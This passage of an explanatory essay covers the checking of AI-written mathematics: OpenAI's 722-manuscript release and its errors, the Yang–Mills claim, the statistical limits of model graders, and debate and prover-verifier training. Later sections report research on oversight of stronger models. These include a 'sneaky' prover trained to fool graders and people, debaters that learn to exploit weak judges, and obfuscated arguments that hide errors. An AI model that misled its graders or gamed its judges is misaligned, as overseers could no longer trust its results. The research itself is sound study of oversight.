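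The checks also came in a different order. Hales's referees had read most of his argument before anyone formalised it. With Navier–Stokes, the formal proof came first, and mathematicians are still trying to follow the reasoning. They know from the formal proof that the effort is worthwhile, but they still have to read the argument themselves.

### 722 manuscripts at once

The release of 6 October came from a test in which OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the 722 manuscripts form 372 "families", each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an independent guide to part of the release, lists claims as varied as a much faster method of multiplying large matrices and a proof that five colours aren't enough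 to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from the end of November. That figure may be out of date, because it matches one from the week of the release. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote in Information Age (2026) that week that OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 of the main results, and 300 is 42% of 722. OpenAI promised to keep adding formal proofs, so the share in December could be higher.

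Coverage by formal proofs may also be uneven. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven of them relevant and found only one with a formal proof.

### Withdrawals and corrections

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on the same mistake. A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected that step, so nobody can have formalised the argument as written.

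OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Some changes repaired proofs or corrected claims, while others only clarified hypotheses or updated a citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, whereas Infobae, relying on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

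The seventeen manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the true error rate because it mostly reflects what people noticed in the first days. In late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. That could mean that the remaining manuscripts are mostly sound or that few people have read them closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about results without a Lean proof.

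The errors may also come in groups, because several manuscripts in a family can rely on one construction. A single mistake can then invalidate all of them, as the sign error did. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, wasn't surprised that an error had spread. He thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

### How the results were selected

The 372 families are about 9% of the 4,000 problems. If the model wrote a complete-looking proof for every problem, someone or something had to separate the good proofs from the bad. Lean can do this for the formalised results. For the rest, the quality of the release depends on how many flawed proofs passed selection.

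Suppose that each family answers one problem and that at least half of the 372 main results are sound. Then at most 186 are flawed, out of roughly 3,800 problems that the model failed to solve, so the selection must have let through fewer than 5% of the flawed proofs. By comparison, Grayzel's figure for GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad proofs was about 18%. The selection at OpenAI could have been easier than this suggests, because the model may have admitted failure on many problems, leaving fewer flawed proofs to catch.

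Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. He presents this as a matter of open science, but it would also help with checking. Outsiders could use the failed attempts to see whether the model usually detected its own failures, and how hard it was to tell its good proofs from its bad ones. OpenAI has released statistics on the number of attempts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families.

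### Too few people to read it

If the 300 formalised results correspond to 300 manuscripts, the other 422 would take about 5,000 hours at First Proof's pace of 12 hours each, or roughly 630 working days. Split among 300 mathematicians, that is about two days each, which seems modest.

Finding the right 300 people is difficult. Only a few may know enough to check a given manuscript, and they have other work. First Proof's organisers recruited referees in advance and limited answers to 12 pages, whereas OpenAI published first and left mathematicians to decide whether to read anything. Even choosing what to read takes time. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called the list of summaries, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

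The writing slows the work. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed one improvement, better citation of other authors in the papers he looked at.

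A poorly written paper can still contain a correct proof, but an expert who gives up halfway hasn't checked it. Mathematicians usually ignore doubtful manuscripts until the author explains them properly. That works badly here because some of these manuscripts probably solve important problems, and they have no human author who can answer a referee's questions.

### Why OpenAI released them anyway

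OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that it aims to push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics. It presents the Lean proofs and the details of how it got the results as a contribution to openness. It plans to fund workshops and conferences on the major results, and promises better explanations and citations in future releases. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished articles, and warns that some of the unformalised results may have problems.

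There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision to publish before referees had approved every manuscript. If it had waited, mathematicians might have spent months on problems that the model had already solved. Publication also lets the people who know a subject best look for errors, and OpenAI keeps the earlier version of any manuscript it corrects, so readers can see what was wrong.

The strongest objection is that OpenAI left most of the checking to people who hadn't agreed to do it. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of computation on ChatGPT Pro, but a referee might need several times as long to check it. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, objects to a system in which human checking starts only after a company has presented hundreds of machine-written texts. Townsend's proposal would have answered part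 of this objection without keeping anything secret for long, since OpenAI could have published the formalised results first and the others as their Lean proofs became available.

OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group had recommended that companies publish the prompts, the computing time and, as far as possible, formal proofs. According to Engadget, OpenAI left out the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. Mediafax reports that the group says its involvement doesn't validate the results and that the mathematical community still has to examine them, so Engadget seems to be mistaken in saying that the group confirmed the results.

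### "A serious hallucination"

Few experts are available, so the obvious alternative is to ask a model. Lee asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about at least one of the high-profile results. Its response called the result "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing or circulating it as a proof without a complete expert audit.

One OpenAI model's verdict on another's work, as Information Age quotes it, isn't much evidence that the result is wrong, because it doesn't point to a false step that a mathematician could check. Lee doesn't identify the result, so readers can't find out whether it has a Lean proof. If it does, the grading model was probably wrong about the theorem, though it could still have been right about the paper.

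The model may also have reacted as much to the kind of claim as to the argument. Most manuscripts that announce a breakthrough on a famous problem are wrong, and until recently a grader that dismissed them all would nearly always have been right. Dismissing them all becomes much less reliable once a new prover can solve some of these problems.

How often a rejection is correct also depends on the share of manuscripts that are sound. Suppose that 90 of 100 manuscripts were sound and that GPT-5.6 Sol had the error rates of GPT-5.2 Pro on QEDBench. It would reject about six of the ten flawed manuscripts and eight of the 90 sound ones, so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes. A pass wouldn't establish that a manuscript is sound either, since the model would accept nearly four in ten flawed ones.

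Researchers could use the release to measure how reliable such verdicts are. They could give a grader the manuscripts with Lean proofs, without mentioning that the proofs exist, and count how many it rejects. They would have to read each rejected manuscript before counting the rejection as a mistake, because Hansen's finding shows that a manuscript may contain a flawed argument even though Lean has accepted a different proof of the same theorem. If the grader wrongly rejected 30 out of 300, its false fail rate would be around 10%, give or take three or four points. Researchers could also test whether it finds the known errors in the original versions of the withdrawn and corrected manuscripts. There are only seventeen of these, too few for a precise estimate, and some had only minor corrections.

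### Yang–Mills and the five physicists

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework physicists use to describe the electromagnetic, strong and weak forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but mathematicians haven't been able to make it rigorous. The Millennium Prize problem is to prove that the quantum version of the theory exists and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the quantum theory exists.

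In this case OpenAI did wait for a formal proof. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a critical post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, quotes the company's timeline. The model produced a written proof on 9 September. Because the proof was long and complex, OpenAI postponed the release until the Lean version was finished on 16 October. It announced the result ten days later without publishing either version. Instead, it gave both to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross, which wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

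On 10 November, the physicists said they were satisfied. As Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains, they had checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem. They had not refereed the 1,147-page proof and didn't claim to fully understand it. They then published the roughly one million lines of Lean code.

This was a sensible use of five experts. At First Proof's pace of roughly an hour per page, refereeing the written proof would have taken more than 1,100 hours. Lean had checked the reasoning, so the committee could concentrate on the statement, which Lean can't check. But while the proof was secret, nobody outside could check either part, and OpenAI's mathematical advisory group called for its immediate release. The committee published the 1,147 pages later in November, according to *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026),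 another post on the same blog.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

Once the Lean code was public, debate shifted from whether the proof was correct to what it proved. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), also from that blog, objects that OpenAI has proved only "weak existence", which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory.

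Mathematicians build such a theory from approximations, for example on a grid in a finite box, then make the grid finer and the box larger. A weak existence proof shows that some sequence of these approximations converges to a limit. It doesn't show that every such sequence has the same limit, and it establishes little about the limit's properties. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that OpenAI's paper disclaims both the mass gap and the uniqueness of the limit as the box becomes infinitely large.

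A reader commenting under *Secret Unified Physics Slop* explained why this could matter. A theory that satisfies the usual axioms might still turn out to be a theory of particles that never interact, built in a complicated way. The comment predates the release of the Lean code, so it describes what a checker should look for rather than a known fault in the proof.

Arthur Jaffe, one of the five physicists, wrote the official description of the problem with Edward Witten, so their opinions on what it was meant to ask count for a lot. Witten has called the proof a "very important milestone". But a result can be an important milestone without meeting the exact terms of the prize, and approval of the Lean statement doesn't by itself answer the critics' objection about weak existence. More computation can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every line of the Lean proof and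 still disagree about what it had to prove.

OpenAI also claimed results on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, and on what it called a unified completion of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and forces apart from gravity. The committee's assessments of these results are highly incomplete, according to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. The post also argues that OpenAI badly misdescribed the second result, because the theory in the manuscript has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. If so, even a flawless formal proof that the theory exists wouldn't support OpenAI's description.

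## What a grader is worth once the graded model is as strong

More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release still had no Lean proof at the end of November, and experts will probably read only some of the manuscripts. To estimate what share of the manuscripts is sound, experts can have a model grade them all and then check a random sample themselves to estimate the model's error. How much expert work this saves depends on how closely the model agrees with the experts, and the saving has a proven limit when the model is no better at grading than the prover is at proving.

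### Correcting a grader with a few human verdicts

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the corrected estimate of the share of sound proofs is

average grader score over all proofs + average of (human score − grader score) over the checked proofs

For example, suppose a grader passes 360 of 1,000 proofs. Experts read a random 100 of the 1,000 and pass 30, while the grader passed 36 of the same 100. The experts' pass rate on this sample is 0.06 lower than the grader's, so the estimated share of all 1,000 proofs that experts would pass is 0.36 − 0.06, or 30%.

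Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average for any number of graded and checked proofs. This is true however biased the grader is, because the experts' sample measures the bias.

A better grader makes the estimate more precise. Suppose 30% of the proofs are sound and the grader errs on 15% of sound proofs and 15% of flawed ones. With 100 expert verdicts and no grader, the estimate has a typical random error of 4.6 percentage points. Adding an unlimited number of grader scores reduces this to 3.8 points. Multiplying every grader score in the formula by a suitable weight, here about 0.64, reduces it to 3.4 points.

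The weight matters most when sound proofs are rare. If only 5% of proofs are sound, the unweighted correction needs almost three times as many expert verdicts as ignoring the grader. With the best weight, the correction is never worse than ignoring the grader.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate how much the best weight can save. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the humans', the grader can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by a factor of at most

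1 / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.7 the limit is about 2, so 100 human verdicts plus the grader's scores give as precise an estimate as about 200 verdicts alone. More grader scores can't raise the limit. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data.

The table shows the largest possible saving for graders that are equally accurate on sound and flawed proofs.

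| Grader's accuracy | 50 proofs in 100 sound | 10 in 100 sound | 1 in 100 sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 25.3 | 9.7 | 2.0 |

The savings are the same whether 90 or 99 proofs in 100 are sound. A grader is therefore most useful when the prover succeeds about half the time. As the prover gets better at a given set of problems, the saving from a grader that stays 95% accurate falls from a factor of 5.3 to 1.2.

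Errors in the human verdicts also limit the saving. If a single judge errs on about 5% of proofs, as the Open Proof Corpus suggests, even a perfect grader would disagree with the judge that often, and the saving on a balanced collection couldn't exceed a factor of about five.

A corrected estimate can still be too imprecise to rank models. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tests the correction with true verdicts for only 5% of the answers. The resulting rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.77 on GPQA and 0.79 on Omni-MATH, but the 95% intervals ran from about 0.45 to 0.9.

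### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem concerns a grader that is no more accurate than the prover, the model it grades. The grader's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the ground truth, and the prover's is the share of its answers that are correct. If the grader's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the prover's, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the grader can't reduce the number of human verdicts needed by more than half.

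The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Both the grader and the humans give pass-or-fail verdicts.
- The humans check a random sample, not proofs chosen because they look doubtful.
- The goal is an unbiased estimate of the prover's average score.
- The method uses only the verdicts, and no information about the individual problems.

Dorner and colleagues extend the result to graders that give a probability instead of a verdict, though only for the weighted correction.

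The main proof is mostly algebra, but an appendix gives a shorter argument, simplified here. Let b be the share of the prover's proofs that are sound.

1. Sort the proofs into those the grader passes and those it fails. If a share x of a group is sound, the verdicts in that group have variance x(1 − x). Let M be the average of this over all the proofs. Without the grader, the variance is b(1 − b), so ρ² = 1 − M / (b(1 − b)).
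2. Imagine guessing each human verdict at random, and guessing "sound" with probability x. The guess is wrong with probability 2x(1 − x), so the overall error rate is 2M.
3. Guessing at random can't beat the best fixed rule. Someone who knows only the grader's verdict can follow it, reverse it, pass everything or fail everything. If the grader is no more accurate than the prover, none of these rules beats passing everything, which is wrong on a share 1 − b of the proofs. So 2M is at least 1 − b.
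4. Putting this into the formula from step 1 gives ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b). The largest possible saving is therefore a factor of 2b, which can't exceed 2.

The main idea, in step 3, is that a program that passes every proof without reading it is at least as accurate as a grader weaker than the prover, so the grader's verdicts add limited information. The last step also gives a stricter limit than the theorem's headline. If the prover is right 60% of the time, a grader no more accurate than the prover can save a factor of at most 1.2. A factor of 2 is possible only if the prover is nearly always right.

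Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on human comparisons of chatbot answers. On the comparisons, the largest possible saving was always below a factor of 2. On MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when the leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Even GPT-4 couldn't save a factor of 2 when it graded the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the choice of model.

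The theorem doesn't limit every use of a grader. Someone looking for a few sound proofs among hundreds doesn't need an unbiased average, and can have experts read only the ones the grader accepts. Aletheia's checks saved experts a lot of reading this way, even though most of the answers that passed were wrong.

### Whether grading is easier than solving

The limit of 2 applies only if grading is no easier than solving. The limit rises to 4 if the grader makes half as many mistakes as the prover, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. Many people expect grading to be easier, because a grader only has to check an existing argument.

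There is some evidence for this. Naik and colleagues found that small open models came within about 10% of frontier models at grading, although frontier models are much better at solving problems. But applying the theorem requires comparing the grader's accuracy with the prover's on the same problems.

In QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro misgraded about 18 proofs in 100, while the provers failed on about 32 problems in 100. Grading was therefore easier than solving was for the average prover, and the theorem would allow a saving by a factor of about 3.5. But GPT-5.2 Pro's published error rates correspond to a correlation of about 0.57 with the experts' grades, which gives a factor of only about 1.5. The saving is smaller because GPT-5.2 Pro passed too many flawed proofs, even with a marking scheme.

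How much easier grading is than solving depends on the kind of solution. If the problem is to find an object with certain properties, a program can often check the object in seconds, however hard it was to find. Formal proofs are also designed to be easy to check. A proof in ordinary prose leaves steps out, and a grader may have to prove a missing step to decide whether it is routine. When the missing step is the hardest part of the argument, as in several answers in First Proof's second batch, grading can be nearly as hard as solving.

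Results on Hard2Verify suggest that as provers improve, their remaining mistakes become harder to find, so the advantage may also shrink. A grader will therefore probably be less accurate on the next prover than it was on earlier ones.

### Keeping a grader or replacing it

Evaluators who want to track progress over several years must either keep the same grader or replace it. A fixed grader, such as ProofGrader, which always uses o3, applies the same standard to every prover, so the scores look comparable. But provers quickly overtake a fixed grader.

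Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, gives an idea of how fast models are improving. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). That 17-point gain in 13 months is about the same as the gain from GPT-4 to o1, which appeared 21 months apart. If the index is a fair guide, using GPT-5 to grade GPT-6 Astra is roughly like using GPT-4 to grade o1. The index measures general ability, though, and a model can be better or worse at grading than its score suggests.

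An outdated grader can rank provers in the wrong order, which is worse than scoring them imprecisely. Dorner and colleagues demonstrated this by using GPT-4's answers to MMLU questions, 84% of which were correct, as the answer key. They graded Claude Sonnet and several invented models, which they made by replacing some of Claude's wrong answers with right ones. The better an invented model was, the lower it ranked. When Claude and GPT-4 had given the same wrong answer, Claude got credit for it, and the improved model lost that credit by answering correctly.

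High accuracy isn't enough to prevent this. In another of their experiments, a simulated grader that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random ranked the models almost perfectly. Random mistakes affect all provers similarly and average out over many questions, but mistakes the grader shares with weaker provers don't average out, because only the stronger provers lose points for avoiding them.

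Replacing the grader solves this problem but makes old and new scores hard to compare. On ProofBench, when graders had no reference solution or marking scheme, switching from GPT-4o to the stricter o3 would have lowered the average score for the same proofs by about 1.7 points out of 7.

One solution is to keep the old proofs and regrade them with the new grader. This is affordable, since GPT-OSS-120B graded 200 proofs for $0.32. All the provers then have scores from the same grader, but scores published in earlier years no longer apply. The new grader can still be biased towards some provers, such as those from its own family.

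Correcting the grader's scores with human verdicts is more reliable. If every score estimates what experts would say, evaluators can replace the grader and still compare new scores with old ones. But they can't measure a grader's bias once and reuse the result, because the bias may differ from prover to prover. They need a new sample of expert verdicts for each prover, and once the provers are as strong as the grader, that sample has to be at least half as large as it would be without a grader.

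### When the ground truth is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the ground truth is correct, which becomes less realistic as the problems get harder. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematical problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 contains the hardest ones. Experts wrote and reviewed the problems, but *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of these errors may not have made the official answer wrong, but 42% is far more than the few percent that evaluators usually allow for.

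Such errors matter more as provers improve. Suppose the ground truth is wrong on 5% of problems. If a prover gets half of all the problems wrong, most of its lost points come from its own mistakes. If it gets only 2% wrong, more than two-thirds of its lost points come from errors in the ground truth. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, so it missed about one of the 43 problems. It could not have scored that high if a few of the official answers had still been wrong.

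The correction formula can't help with this because it adjusts the grader's scores to match the human verdicts, including mistaken ones. If experts overlook a certain kind of gap and the grader notices it, the formula treats the grader as too harsh. When the grader is stronger than the experts, the correction can make a good estimate worse.

Evaluators can find some errors in the ground truth by asking more experts to review the cases where a strong model disagrees with it. This takes much less work than checking everything again, but it misses errors that the model shares with the ground truth, such as a false proof that is labeled correct and that the model also accepts.

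They can also replace a test when it becomes too easy. On an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, says GPQA dates from the end of 2023 and lasted about two years before models reached its ceiling. He considers this a success, since many tests last only months. GPQA was expensive because several experts reviewed each question.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that tests can no longer be text-only, short, easy to grade and easier for human experts than for models all at once. It suggests accepting work that is hard to grade and judging it in the ways people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 IMO, for example, the official judges graded solutions by AI systems with the same criteria as for the human contestants. It also suggests setting unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check.

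Open problems don't need a grader if a program can check their solutions. Burnham says the main difficulty is coming up with problems that are unsolved, interesting and checkable in this way. For other open problems, evaluators still have to rely on formal proofs, human judges or model graders.

### Training provers to write readable solutions

The factor-of-two limit would matter less if provers wrote proofs that were much easier to check than to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to achieve this at OpenAI by training a large prover to satisfy a much smaller grader. Unlike in the joint training of DeepSeek's grader and prover, a program could check every final answer, because the researchers used grade-school problems with known solutions. The training went through several rounds:

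1. The researchers train the small grader to tell solutions with right answers from solutions with wrong ones.
2. They then train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the grader. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the grader.
3. The new solutions go into the training data for the next grader, which learns to reject the tricks that worked in the previous round.

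For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, judged this prover's solutions more slowly and less accurately than those it wrote before the training.

The helpful prover's solutions stayed readable. By the last round, the contractors could judge them about as well as the original model's, and more of them were correct. However, the prover remained less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

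The sneaky prover needed more training to fool each new grader, which suggests that the graders became more robust. Its mistakes also became subtler, and in a pilot study the contractors got worse at spotting them, though the researchers warn that the study had design flaws. If the result holds, the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

Training worked when the grader had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation, but became unstable when the grader had used a ten-thousandth. When the grader was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read, and the grader didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a grader similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the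 cause.

This is encouraging for anyone who has to check a stronger model, because a weak grader was useful and an equally strong one was not. But the results come from one set of easy problems, and the training needs a reliable way to know which solutions are wrong, which is missing for research proofs. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a prover trained on problems with known answers would also write readable solutions to other problems, but they didn't test this.

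They also suggest letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to rewrite its solution as a readable proof, which might avoid the loss of accuracy. Later projects, such as the grading of the 2026 USAMO solutions, have used a simpler form of rewriting. However, the rewriting model may repair a gap without flagging it, and the grader then approves a proof that the prover never wrote. Mathematicians found some of OpenAI's autumn 2026 manuscripts unreadable, which suggests that better proofs aren't automatically easier to read.

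### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is another way to make checking easier. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. For a proof, one model would defend the argument and the other would attack it. The judge would only have to decide whether the step under attack is wrong, not find the error.

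Early experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in three such studies were more accurate with debate than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But in many of these experiments the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge quotations from it. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge could see everything, as is usual when grading a proof.

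*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this situation with programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 on correct and on incorrect solutions.

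| Task | Debater (solves) | Judge (solves) | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | GPT-OSS-120B (68%) | GPT-OSS-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

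The two small differences could be due to chance. In the three pairs with large gains, false passes fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false fails hardly changed. That reduction would be valuable in training, where false passes do the most harm. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique is enough and uses less compute. The prompt also mattered. With a simpler one, the gain for the first pair was only 7.3 points.

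Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues say.

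If they are right, debate passes the critic's ability on to the judge but doesn't add to it. Someone who fully trusted the critic could just use its verdict. Debate is useful when the stronger model might be mistaken or misleading and the judge is more trustworthy. It can't reveal an error that the critic doesn't notice, and a critic that is a copy of the prover may well have the same blind spots. On the Open Proof Corpus, most graders did worst when grading their own proofs.

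People may benefit more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known technologies, such as mirror life. They selected the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. After the debate, the human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

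This is evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is not a high score when there are two possible answers. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, and that score isn't clearly better than guessing in a group that size. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3%.

The results for model judges were mixed, and the paper's title is a little too negative about them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

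Researchers have also started using debate to train models. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training models to debate before a weaker judge improved their mathematical reasoning, but the models also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues found that models exploited the reward less when trained with debate than with ordinary training by a model grader. Debate may therefore slow the exploitation of a grader, but it doesn't prevent it.

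Long proofs are a harder test than any of these. A prover can spread a mistake over so many steps that the critic suspects the conclusion is false but can't identify the step that fails. The judge then has to weigh a detailed argument against a vague objection. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate meant to reduce this problem, but Elasky and colleagues' experiment used a simpler form, on tasks where a program could determine who was right.
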